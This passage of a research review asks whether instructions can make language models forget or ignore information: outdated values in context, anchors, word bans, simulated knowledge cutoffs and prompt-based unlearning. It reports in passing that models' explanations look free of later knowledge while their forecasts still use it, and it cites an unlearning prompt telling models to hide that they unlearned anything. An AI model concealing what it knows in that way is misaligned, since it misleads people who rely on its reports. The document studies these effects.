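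A correction can also add to the competition by repeating the old information. Some of the dialogues contained a reminder that a specific earlier preference, mentioned by name, no longer applied. When Guo and colleagues moved this reminder closer to the question, the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o made no such errors with the reminder in either position. Similarly, "Forget 555-0142" puts a second copy of the number closer to the end of the context, while "forget the old number" does not.

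### Telling a model not to think of something

A model can represent a concept internally without writing it, as Anthropic's *Global workspace* describes, so we can infer little about its activations from what it doesn't write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether an instruction can change what a model represents. Lindsey asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums".

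To get a vector for the word, Lindsey asked each model to "tell me about" it, recorded the activations and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations aligned with that vector while the model wrote its sentence. In all the models, the word was more strongly represented after "think about" than after "don't think about", but in most of them it stayed somewhat above the baseline even after "don't think about". The gap usually appeared in the second half of the layers. Mentioning the word in a negative sentence, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", had much less effect or none, so the models were responding to more than the presence of "don't".

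Lindsey did not include a prompt that never mentioned the word. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, a replication on an open model from Google, added one. It also used a second model to translate the activations into English descriptions, and a third to score from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the word. The average score was 54.4 after "think about", 1.2 after "don't think about" and 0.04 when the word never came up. By this measure, very little of the word remained after "don't think about". However, the scores cover only eight words and depend on two other models' interpretations. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeated the original experiment on 14 open models of widely varying size. After "don't think about", the word's presence in the activations was close to the baseline but often slightly above it.

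In four of Gemma's 2,500 "don't think about" trials, the model changed the sentence it was supposed to copy. When asked not to think about snow, it copied "covered with snow" as "covered with white", so the instruction affected what it did with a word it could still read.

All these measurements come from sentences the models wrote after the instruction, where the causal mask lets the instruction have an effect, so they do not show that an instruction changed the record of earlier text. Lindsey suggests that the instruction may mark the tokens of the coming sentence as more or less worth attending to, which would change their keys. The effect appears even in models with under a billion parameters, which makes a simple mechanism like this more plausible than anything like deliberate thought control, but nobody has yet traced the mechanism.

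People told not to think of a white bear may think of it more. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for a similar rebound in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their 5,000 prompts introduced a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next. Their baseline was the word's average probability after the longest stretches of text, when they assumed the instruction had lost most of its effect.

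The forbidden word was generally more likely soon after the instruction than at this baseline. The rebound was strongest when the intervening text was about the same topic and weakest when it repeated earlier material. GPT-OSS-20B showed little rebound, or the reverse. Mann and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time and found that 15 to 20 of them, out of more than a thousand, typically accounted for at least 80% of the effect. Of all the heads, 26.7% made the forbidden word more likely and 29.7% made it less likely.

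These results do not show that the prohibition caused the rebound. Language models often repeat words from their context, so "do not mention the Eiffel" could make "Eiffel" more probable just by containing it. The comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, including the forbidden word. A fairer comparison would mention the word without forbidding it. The choice of baseline also forces the average effect to zero after the longest texts, so the experiment cannot show a rebound that lasts.

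Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, came closer to that comparison. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as a request to describe an arctic environment, followed by "include white bear in the description", "do not mention white bear", or nothing. The model named the concept in 48.3% of answers when told to include it, 10.0% when the prompt did not bring it up, and none when told not to mention it. They excluded answers that named a forbidden concept from their analysis, which may partly explain the zero. Still, there was no sign that forbidding a concept made the model more likely to name it.

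Inside the model, the result depended on which tokens and layers were probed. On the tokens for the concept itself, a probe in the fourth layer gave average scores of 0.883 after "do not mention" and 0.873 after "include". A probe should detect a concept in the words that name it, but the instruction came before those words and could have changed how the model represented them. In that layer, it made almost no difference. At the last token of the text, the forbidden concept was easiest to detect in the early layers and faded in the later ones, while a concept the model had been told to include stayed strong. The prohibition seems to have changed what the model passed on more than how it had represented the words.

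The forbidden concept still had some influence on the answers. When the model had to avoid mentioning self-harm, for example, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. On average, its answers were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that never raised it. Some of this effect may just be a sensible response to an instruction that introduced the subject.

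*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that when a model was already very likely to say a forbidden word, the amount of attention on that word barely differed between obeying and disobeying. The word received 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed the instruction and 1.1% when it failed, while the words "do not" received 0.6% either way. The toy calculation treats a share of attention as a share of influence, but in a real model the effect also depends on what the values contain and what later layers do with them.

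Later layers can replace an answer that the model has already formed. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) trained models to withhold particular facts when instructed to forget them. The models' internal state pointed to the correct answer until the final layer, where it switched to "forgot".

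## Does a forget instruction reduce interference from earlier text in a prompt?

In people, a forget cue given between the old material and the new removed most or all of the interference. Wang and Sun put a forget instruction in much the same position in a language model's prompt, but it barely reduced interference.

### Finding the latest value

The prompt contains an instruction to act as a secretary and keep track of certain items, called keys, followed by a stream of updates. At the end, the model has to give the current value of each key. A short stream with two keys might read "visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock; tools: ruler; visual art: seascape; tools: hammer". The right answers are "seascape" and "hammer".

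In the main experiment, Wang and Sun used 46 keys and gave each one between 3 and 400 values, so the longest streams contained 18,400 pairs. They shuffled the updates but never put two for the same key in a row. All the values for a key came from one category, which made them easy to confuse. The prompt listed the keys before and after the stream.

Accuracy fell almost in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates per key, *n*:

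accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* log₂ *n*

Each doubling of *n* therefore lowers accuracy by about *b* percentage points. If *b* is 15, a model that gets 90% right with 10 updates will get 75% with 20 and 60% with 40. The toy calculation in the previous section produces a similar curve through the middle of its range, although the resemblance doesn't prove that attention is the cause.

Accuracy declined more slowly in larger models. The largest still did relatively well at 400 updates, while all but one of the next size group had dropped to zero. The size of a model's context window made no significant difference. The order of the updates also mattered. When Wang and Sun did not shuffle them, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates, which differed between models, and then collapsed.

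More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control that kept the length fixed. The stream always contained 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of keys the model had to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, got nearly 100% right when asked for two keys and less than 5% when asked for all 46.

Length alone cannot explain that drop. But the number of outdated values per key also stayed the same, so the control mainly shows that reporting many keys at once is hard. Replacing a key's old values with unrelated text of the same length would test interference more directly.

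The models' mistakes are better evidence of interference. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually a value from just before the current one, but with more updates, wrong answers came from much earlier in the stream. At the highest update counts, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, and many of their other wrong answers were among the first few values given for a key.

### Five attempts to reduce the interference

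Wang and Sun tried adding five kinds of text to the stream, usually near the end, after most of the outdated values.

| Intervention | Added text | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forget instruction | "Forget all the previous updates to visual art", and the same for other keys | Gain of less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates; a loss in GPT-4.1 mini |
| Forward focus | A request to pay close attention to the updates that follow | Little change |
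| Soft session reset | A statement that this stream has ended and a new one is starting | Little change |
| Relevance prompt | A request to work out which part of the text matters before answering | No gain in any model; a loss in GPT-4.1 mini |
| Simulated question and answer | A question about the current values, an invented reply, and a new request followed by the remaining updates | Substantial gain in every model tested |

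Misunderstanding the task does not explain these results. In response to the relevance prompt, models correctly stated that the answers were at the very end of the stream, but their answers were no more accurate.

The forget instruction also changed which mistakes the models made. In a version with 20 updates per key, Wang and Sun inserted it before the final third of a key's updates. The wrong answers for that key then clustered around the instruction, and models often gave one of the values just before it. Keys without a forget instruction did not show this pattern. By contrast, people given Bjork's early cue almost never answered with the material they had been told to forget.

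The instruction may have drawn attention to the values it was supposed to remove. It repeats the key's name right after an outdated value, so a model searching for "visual art" has one more match in the wrong place. A model could also misread "current value" as the value at the moment of the instruction. Wang and Sun did not test either explanation.

An experiment on simple corrections shows how this could happen. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used 200 short texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured the probability of each day after "To confirm, the meeting is on". The control texts put a dinner on Thursday instead of the meeting, so both versions contained the word "Thursday".

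In eight of nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, the corrected statement still raised the ratio of Thursday's probability to Monday's, to between about 1.8 and 10 times its value in the control. A model could still answer correctly. If Monday were a thousand times as likely as Thursday in the control, a tenfold increase in the ratio would leave Monday a hundred times as likely.

The experimenters then blocked particular paths of attention. Blocking the answer's attention to the correction increased the old statement's pull in all nine models, so the correction did help. In six of the models, blocking the answer's direct attention to the old statement made no difference. The pull disappeared only when they stopped all later text from attending to that statement. The old day was therefore reaching the answer through later words, including those of the correction, which never mentions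 Thursday. A forget instruction could pass on an old value in the same way.

### Why a simulated conversation worked better

With 150 updates per key, the simulated question and answer made Gemini 2.0 Flash as accurate as it normally was with 30 to 45 updates per key. This is a large improvement, but the model was still far from completely forgetting the earlier text. The simulated question and answer came 120 updates before the end of the stream, so each of the 46 keys had an average of 2.6 values after it. If the model had forgotten everything before that point, it should have been about as accurate as it normally was with three updates per key.

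Such a model would also have made a few mistakes of another kind. With the updates in random order, about three of the 46 keys would have no update among the last 120, so their correct values would come before the boundary.

Wang and Sun suggest that the simulated exchange leads the model to treat the earlier updates as part of a finished task. This is plausible because developers train chat models on conversations in which the earlier questions already have replies and the model has to respond to the latest message. When a sentence in the middle of a long message says that a new stream is starting, the earlier updates are still part of the latest message and have no reply.

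Unlike the soft session reset, though, the successful prompt marked a change of speaker, supplied an invented value for every key and repeated the task just before the last updates. Any of these differences might have caused the improvement. Wang and Sun could have tested them separately by, for example, keeping the change of speaker but leaving out the invented values.

Testing people on an old list reduces interference, and the exchange looks like such a test. The similarity may be superficial, because the model was never tested. Wang and Sun wrote both the question and the reply, and made up the values in the reply.

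Developers can insert a simulated exchange into a prompt, but people using a chat app usually can't write the model's side of the conversation. The closest they can come is to open a new chat and paste in only the current information. This is more thorough than any instruction, but it also removes useful material.

*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested the effect of removing earlier text on two small models, Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Whenever a model reversed its answer during a conversation, the experimenters asked it the original question and a paraphrase, each in a fresh context. This reduced the number of cases in which a model persisted in a false claim from 2 in 200 to none. But in separate conversations that contained a genuine correction, the number of right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh context did not include the correction.

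A more selective method suppresses only the outdated entries. *Learning to Forget* added a small network to a language model that detects when a newer entry has replaced an older one and sharply reduces attention to the older one. The modified model gave the latest value correctly 99.5% of the time with five updates and 97.0% with ten. The unmodified model and four other methods stayed below 18%. One of those methods faded entries by age alone, so success seems to have depended on identifying which entries were outdated.

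This toy model had 793,000 parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the smallest model in Wang and Sun's experiment. Its unmodified version failed even at levels that larger models handle easily. But Guo and colleagues got a similar improvement in larger models by changing the attention scores directly.

### What Wang and Sun did not test

All of the interventions came after most of the outdated values. A sentence at the start, such as "only the last value of each key will count", might work better, since the model could take it into account while processing every value. Wang and Sun also did not test an instruction after the whole stream, which would correspond to Bjork's late cue. The final question already serves partly as such an instruction, because it is only about current values.

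They also used only one verb, "forget", so their results don't show whether "you needn't remember the earlier values" would work better than "you needn't recall the earlier values", the contrast that Turvey and Wittlinger examined in people. They didn't test whether the model could still recover the earlier values. A simple test would include the instruction and then ask for the first value of each key, or offer several values and ask which ones had appeared.

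The models had to find the answers in the text themselves. A model that can run code could avoid most of the problem by writing a short program that goes through the stream and stores only the latest value for each key. The model would have to write a correct program, but not choose between hundreds of similar words.

Wang and Sun finished their experiments on 5 May 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

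### Newer models

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Sourav Chattaraj and Kanak Raj gave nearly the same task to 39 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. They asked for the first value of each key as well as the last, but did not include a forget instruction.

With three values per key, the models averaged 94% accuracy for both the first value and the last. They still gave the first value correctly 96% of the time with 50 values per key and 73% with 100. With 300, accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the last. Models can therefore easily state old values long after newer ones have replaced them, at least when nobody has told them to forget the old ones.

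Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's accuracy across all levels in a score with a maximum of about 188. Scores varied widely between models.

| Model | Score for first values | Score for last values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 156.1 | 120.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o3 | 185.8 | 76.0 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |

Claude 4.5 Opus scored close to the maximum on both questions, so the weakness is avoidable in language models. But newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 scored lower on last values than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Contrary to Wang and Sun's finding, model size did not significantly predict scores on last values.

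Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did well on first values but badly on last ones. The six in the study averaged about 55 on last values, compared with about 91 for the other models. Wang and Sun had also found little benefit from reasoning. In three of the four model pairs they compared, the reasoning version did the same as the ordinary one or worse.

Some of these scores may reflect something other than interference. Both o1 and o4-mini scored exactly 22.0 on last values, the score a model would get if it answered every question correctly with three values per key and none correctly with ten or more. Since o1 could still find every first value among 300, it seems very unlikely that interference from only ten values caused it to fail. It may have misinterpreted the question, or the scoring may have been faulty. Llama-3.2-3B's results are also odd,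 with 0% of first values correct at the easiest level and 76% at the hardest.

The results also varied more between runs than gradual interference would predict. With 200 or more values per key, the same model often got more than 85% of the last values right in one run and less than 5% in another. If old values competed separately for each of the 46 keys, most runs should contain a mixture of right and wrong answers. It looks more as if the model applies one rule to the whole list, sometimes the wrong one. An instruction might help with that kind of mistake even if it cannot reduce competition between individual values, but Chattaraj and Raj did not test any.

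They found fewer invented answers than Wang and Sun did. When models got a key's last value wrong, 56.1% of the wrong answers were other values of that key, 42.5% gave no value, and only 0.2% were values from outside the stream. Both studies found that models often choose an outdated value, but they differ on what happens when the interference is severe.

Models handle everyday corrections much more easily than these streams. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, a statement such as "Alice lives in New York" could be followed later by "Alice moved to Boston", with questions about where people lived after every two statements. The models were close to perfect on all ten tasks without any instruction to forget. If Dana has changed her phone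 number once, a current model will probably use the new one whether or not the user adds "forget the old one".

The same experiment included instructions to behave like a person with limited memory, because the researchers wanted to simulate human users and the models' memory was too good for that. Telling a model to imitate a human participant did not change its score on a task of repeating lists of digits. It still recalled 20, while people averaged about seven. Mentioning that human memory is limited helped in a few models. The instructions had a consistent effect only when the task was to retell a story, where a model can easily leave things out.

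The researchers then had each model write what it needed into a store with only four entries and answer from the store alone. Taking the text away made the models' forgetting much more like people's, especially in the short-term memory tasks, whereas instructing them to forget mostly had not.

### Telling a model to ignore a number

A model might need to disregard irrelevant text as well as outdated values. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues showed that irrelevant context can substantially harm a model's reasoning, as Mittal notes in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026). The most direct later tests of instructions to ignore such text have used anchors, which are numbers that shift an estimate towards them.

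Anchors affect people too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

Lou and Sun (Yifan Sun, not Wang's co-author) used questions from a forecasting game in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The prompt gave the temperature a week earlier, 68°F, and another player's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers to the two versions differed by 15.3 degrees, almost as much as the 16 degrees between the predictions. When Lou and Sun added a sentence saying that the hint came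 from an expert and asking the model to "please ignore" it, the difference was 15.6 degrees.

The other questions gave similar results. For each one, we can divide the difference between the model's two average answers by the difference between the two predictions:

anchoring = (answer with high prediction − answer with low prediction) / (high prediction − low prediction)

A value of 0 means that the prediction had no effect, and 1 means that the answer moved as far as the prediction did. Over the 12 questions with predictions of this kind, Lou and Sun's figures for GPT-4 average 0.88 without the instruction and 0.89 with it. For GPT-4o, they average 0.78 without it and 0.88 with it. The instruction did not reduce the predictions' effect and may have increased it.

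The wording may be one reason. The original hint for the Ottawa question named a player, "Tom" or "Sally", while the instruction to ignore it called the source an expert, which might have made the number more convincing. The models also had little other information. When given no prediction, GPT-4 repeated the previous week's 68°F. It is harder to ignore the only new information about a question than an unrelated number.

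Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found that a number affected models' estimates more often when it was relevant to the question. They first asked models whether a quantity was higher or lower than some figure, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for an estimate. The figure clearly affected GPT-4o's answers to 36.7% of the questions, compared with 12.8% when the number came from an unrelated sentence, such as one about a slot machine. For Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode, the rates were 33.3% and 5.0%.

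Huang and colleagues did not tell models to ignore the number. When they told two small models to think carefully before answering, the share of affected questions rose slightly in both. A longer procedure, in which the model set out a standard for its answer and then reconsidered, reduced the share from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama-3.1-8B but did not help Qwen2.5-7B.

Lou and Sun had more success with additional information than with the instruction. When GPT-4 saw both the low (60°F) and the high (76°F) prediction for Ottawa, its answers averaged 68.5°F, close to the answer it gave with neither. But 68 is halfway between the two predictions, so GPT-4 may have just averaged them. On questions where both predictions were too high or too low, its answers were still far off.

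Developers often use one language model to grade another's output. When the model grades a revision, the prompt may still contain the previous grade, which can pull the new grade toward it. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving the attempt number and a previous score. They chose that score at random from below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered the grades in seven of the eight models, by 0.71 points in Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 in GPT-4.1. Claude's pass rate fell by about 22 percentage points.

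Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning to disregard the note did not reduce the overall effect, but they tried it on only one combination of model and task in this part of the study. In a second experiment, on company data that people had already labelled, the warning improved the effect on accuracy. Instructions to ignore earlier text can therefore help in some settings, but a developer would have to test them in each one. Leaving the old grade out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable.

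### Telling a model not to use a word

Instructions about words work far better. Mittal gave o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B rules about the form of their answers, such as avoiding certain words or commas, or ending with an exact phrase. Each prompt contained a writing task, and Mittal added further work, such as a school maths problem, to see whether the models would lose track of the rule.

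With a maths problem added, the models still obeyed the bans on words at or near 100% of the time. Compliance with the ban on commas fell by 11 percentage points in DeepSeek and did not fall in the other models. DeepSeek's compliance with the rule about the final phrase fell by 50 points. Each model answered only six prompts per rule, three times each, so 11 points is two answers out of 18.

Mittal suggests that a ban is easier to follow because it applies to every word the model writes, while a rule about the ending becomes relevant only after hundreds of other words. The rule's position and prominence also seemed to matter. When Mittal put the rule under a heading in capitals and added a reminder after the task, overall compliance rose from 67–88% to 90–100%. Those prompts also left out the original writing task, so the reminder may explain only part of the increase.

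A ban on words requires less of a model than a forget instruction does, because it lists the exact words to avoid and the model doesn't have to work out which of several values is out of date. It also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In Wang and Sun's task, a ban would have to list up to 399 outdated words for every key, and a model that obeyed it perfectly could still give a wrong answer that wasn't on the list.

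The two studies also tested different kinds of forgetting. Mittal checked whether the banned words appeared, which is close to a test of disclosure, while Wang and Sun measured interference. A model that obeys a ban on printing 555-0142 could still show interference by putting a blend of Dana's two numbers on the invitation.

In this respect, a ban resembles the not-to-recall cue, which did not significantly reduce interference in people. Bans have the best record so far among the kinds of instruction given to language models, but mainly because researchers have judged them by what the model writes and not by whether the old material still affects its other answers.

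## Can a prompt stop a model from using what it learned in training?

The outdated values in Wang and Sun's task were in the prompt, so a developer could have deleted them. Editing a prompt cannot delete anything from the weights, so a developer can only use it to tell the model to act as if it had never learned something.

Waiting to see whether predictions come true can take years, so people who test models as forecasters often ask about events that have already happened and tell the model to use only what people knew beforehand.

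### Withholding a fact and reasoning without it

Suppose a user tells a model that its knowledge ends in December 2019, then asks what happened to international travel in 2020. The model replies that it doesn't know, so it passes a test of whether it discloses what it learned about 2020.

The user then asks for a forecast of travel demand in 2020. A forecaster at the end of 2019 would probably have extended the recent trend and predicted growth of, say, 4%. If the model predicts a 70% fall, it is obviously using what it learned about the pandemic. A forecast of 1% growth "given rising health and political risks" is harder to judge. It includes nothing from after 2019, and a cautious forecaster might have written it, but knowledge of the pandemic may have lowered the number. That would be interference, and a tester could detect it only by collecting many forecasts and checking whether they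 lean towards what later happened.

Even a forecast of 4% does not show that the model reasoned without using its knowledge of the pandemic. It could have recalled the pandemic, recognised that nobody in 2019 expected it, and worked out what people would have predicted instead. A forecast made this way is good enough for a novel set in 2019, but it can't be used to measure the model's own forecasting skill.

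### Moving the cutoff date

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared direct questions with indirect ones. They told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B that their memory ended with a certain year, and instructed them to assume they had never learned anything later.

The 675 direct questions were about facts that had changed, such as who the US president is. Another 303 asked what a word means. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock, not a video app. The remaining 689 were indirect. One, with a cutoff of 2018, asked in which year the Tokyo Olympics take place. The expected answer was 2020, because the pandemic had not yet moved the Games to 2021.

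On average, the instruction succeeded on 82.5% of the direct questions, 70.0% of the word meanings and only 19.2% of the indirect questions. The score for word meanings is less impressive than it looks, because any shift towards the older meaning counted as a success, so a model whose definitions changed at random would succeed about half the time.

The score for indirect questions may be too low, because an answer counted as a success only if it changed after the instruction. A model that had never learned about the postponement would say 2020 before and after the instruction, and its answer would count as a failure even though it had nothing to forget.

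*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by keeping only the direct and indirect questions that all the models it tested answered correctly without a cutoff. With the same instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer to 56.7% of the remaining indirect questions, compared with 14.4% in the earlier study. The paper also checked whether the new answer was correct for the cutoff date. By this stricter measure, indirect questions were still harder than direct ones, but by much less than Gao and colleagues had found.

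| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions | Indirect, "think step by step" | Indirect, after recalling the cutoff and dated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7% | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its score on the indirect questions but raised its score on direct questions to 71.0%. Asai and colleagues suspect that writing out the relevant facts brings up events from after the cutoff. Their own method limited the extra writing to two sentences, the first restating the model's cutoff and the second giving relevant facts with their dates. This helped all three models, but they still got between 30% and 41% of the indirect questions wrong.

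Models trained to reason before answering did better in the earlier study. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 72.3% of the indirect questions and o3 on 47.8%, compared with 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models may have worked out what people expected at the time, whereas GPT-4o listed what it had learned. For a question like the one about the Olympics, working out those expectations produces the right answer whether or not the model has disregarded what it learned about the pandemic.

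Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The model correctly answered "no" 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the two recall sentences added. But none of the cutoffs came after the event, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

### Forecasting the past

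This question matters to economists because a model that has memorised past growth figures and share prices can seem to forecast any year in its training data very well. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023, and told it not to use any information from after 2010. They put this instruction in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), in the user's message, or in both. They checked whether the model correctly placed growth above or below 2.5%.

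| Position of the instruction | Accuracy up to 2010 | Refusals after 2010 | Accuracy after 2010, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 97.6% | 1 of 51 | 98.0% |
| User's message | 98.8% | 32 of 50 | 66.7% |
| Both | 97.6% | 38 of 51 | 69.2% |

The results of Lopez-Lira and colleagues are more mixed than their conclusion that such instructions fail. The instruction had no measurable effect when it was in the system prompt. GPT-4o's 98% accuracy there must be recall, because its accuracy was 40% on the few quarters after its training data really ended. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model refused to answer most of the later questions, and its accuracy on the rest fell.

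A model whose training had ended in 2010 could have made some guess about 2017, so a refusal is no substitute for a forecast. The researchers therefore got remembered figures in one condition and mostly refusals in the others.

They ran a similar test on the S&P 500 share index, telling the model before each question to use only information from up to the previous day. Its average error rose only from 0.61% to 0.81%. For dates after its training data ended, the error was about 17% with or without the instruction.

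Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that a model's answers under such an instruction cannot show how well it would have forecast without the later data. The researcher wants to know what a model trained the same way, but only on data up to a given date, would answer. The researcher can observe only the model trained on all the data, with the instruction added. If that model correctly predicts high growth, it may have forecast well or recalled the figure. If it wrongly predicts low growth, it may have forecast badly, or recalled the figure and imitated a mistaken forecaster. Every observed answer is compatible with every answer the model trained only on the earlier data could have given. The same holds for a model trained to forget, as long as the researcher sees only its outputs.

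The proof does not rule out learning something by comparing the model with other models, or with itself on questions it could not have seen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use no knowledge from after 1 January 2023. The answers to 201 questions became known before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and the answers to 276 became known after the latest.

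They scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better:

score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on older and newer questions, as human forecasters did (0.232 on older, 0.243 on newer).

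The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the models' scores on older and newer questions. The remaining gap averaged 0.064 in six ordinary models and 0.086 in three reasoning models, compared with 0.011 in people. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because the models' training data contains much more about elections and wars.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs provides a check. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. But GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have seen.

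The 48% does not mean that half the knowledge disappeared, because hedging also worsens the score. Suppose a model remembers that an event happened and gives it a probability of 98%, for a score of 0.0004. If the instruction makes it hedge and say 70%, the score worsens to 0.09, which closes part of the gap even though the model remembers the event as well as before.

Reading the models' explanations did not expose the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for written reasoning, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet the gap in their scores was 0.097. As with the 1% travel forecast, the explanations looked proper but the probabilities still leaned towards the truth. Extra reasoning helped with questions like the one about the Olympics, but it did not help here, because working out what people expected does not reveal what probability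 the model itself would have chosen.

Later knowledge can also affect tasks that don't obviously involve the future. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a cheerful 2007 article about the housing market. A model trained only on earlier text might label it optimistic, while one that has read about the 2008 crash might label it negative. *DatedGPT* (2026) tests this effect by comparing how two versions of a model rate the same news headline. One version was trained on text up to the previous year, and the other was also trained on later text. In a family of models called PIT, the difference between the two ratings helped predict how the company's shares moved next, which suggests that the later version's ratings drew on knowledge of what followed.

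An alternative to telling the model to ignore what it knows is to remove identifying details from the prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, dates and numbers from transcripts of companies' calls with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta or Microsoft, and in 31% of calls by the smallest third of companies.

Other researchers check the reasoning or correct the score. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that splits a model's explanation into separate claims, checks the date of each and bases the prediction only on those that pass. This should catch a model that cites a later event, but it may not catch later knowledge that shifts a probability without appearing as a claim. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes estimating how much later knowledge has improved a model's results and adjusting for it.

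*DatedGPT* avoids the problem by training each of its models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens from before that model's cutoff. This is the cleanest solution, but the models are far weaker than leading ones, so they can't show how well a leading model would have forecast.

Gao and colleagues argue that even an imperfect cutoff makes tests of forecasting fairer, since it changed some answers in every model. Li and colleagues advise against relying on it and recommend using only questions whose answers became known after training. Their advice is safer for ranking models, because any knowledge the cutoff fails to block favors the model with the most recent training data.

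### Playing someone who knows less

People also struggle to set aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a game in which two mechanics, speaking Spanish, mention a mirror hidden in a warehouse while a character who doesn't know the language listens. When another character asks what the mechanics were talking about, the model playing the listener reveals the mirror's location. A developer could keep the mechanics' words out of the prompt, but the model's ability to understand Spanish is in its weights.

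Models told to act like children can still score far higher on tests than real children. In a pilot study in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real fifth-graders, who are about ten years old, answered 68.7% of the questions on a test correctly, while six models playing fifth-graders scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Newer models were no better at imitating the children. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest score, 98.5%.

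Part of the difficulty may be that a model can't predict which questions a child would get wrong. Imitating a ten-year-old takes more than setting knowledge aside, because ten-year-olds make particular mistakes. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) notes that models with only their initial training on text reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. It suggests using a second model to estimate how likely the simulated person is to know something, and accepting the first model's answer with that probability. The first model then no longer has to determine whether to use what it learned.

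### The case for prompts

Prompts seem to work much better when the goal is only to keep a model from talking about something. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) compared simple instructions and filters with fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. They recommended that anyone developing a training method first check whether it works better than a sentence in the prompt.

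One test compared prompting with an earlier attempt to make Llama 2 7B unlearn the *Harry Potter* books by fine-tuning. The prompt told models to answer "as if you never knew about it" and not to mention having unlearned anything. GPT-4 then rated the answers to 300 questions from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. The prompt halved Llama 2 7B's score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning reduced it more. With only the prompt, the larger Llama 2 13B did better than the fine-tuned 7B model, and GPT-4 did best, by refusing to answer.

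The instruction lowered Llama 2 7B's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%. Fine-tuning the model for 120 steps instead lowered it only to 55.7%. Guessing would give 25%, and a loss of common sense alone should not push the score below that, so the instruction probably disrupted how the model answered questions.

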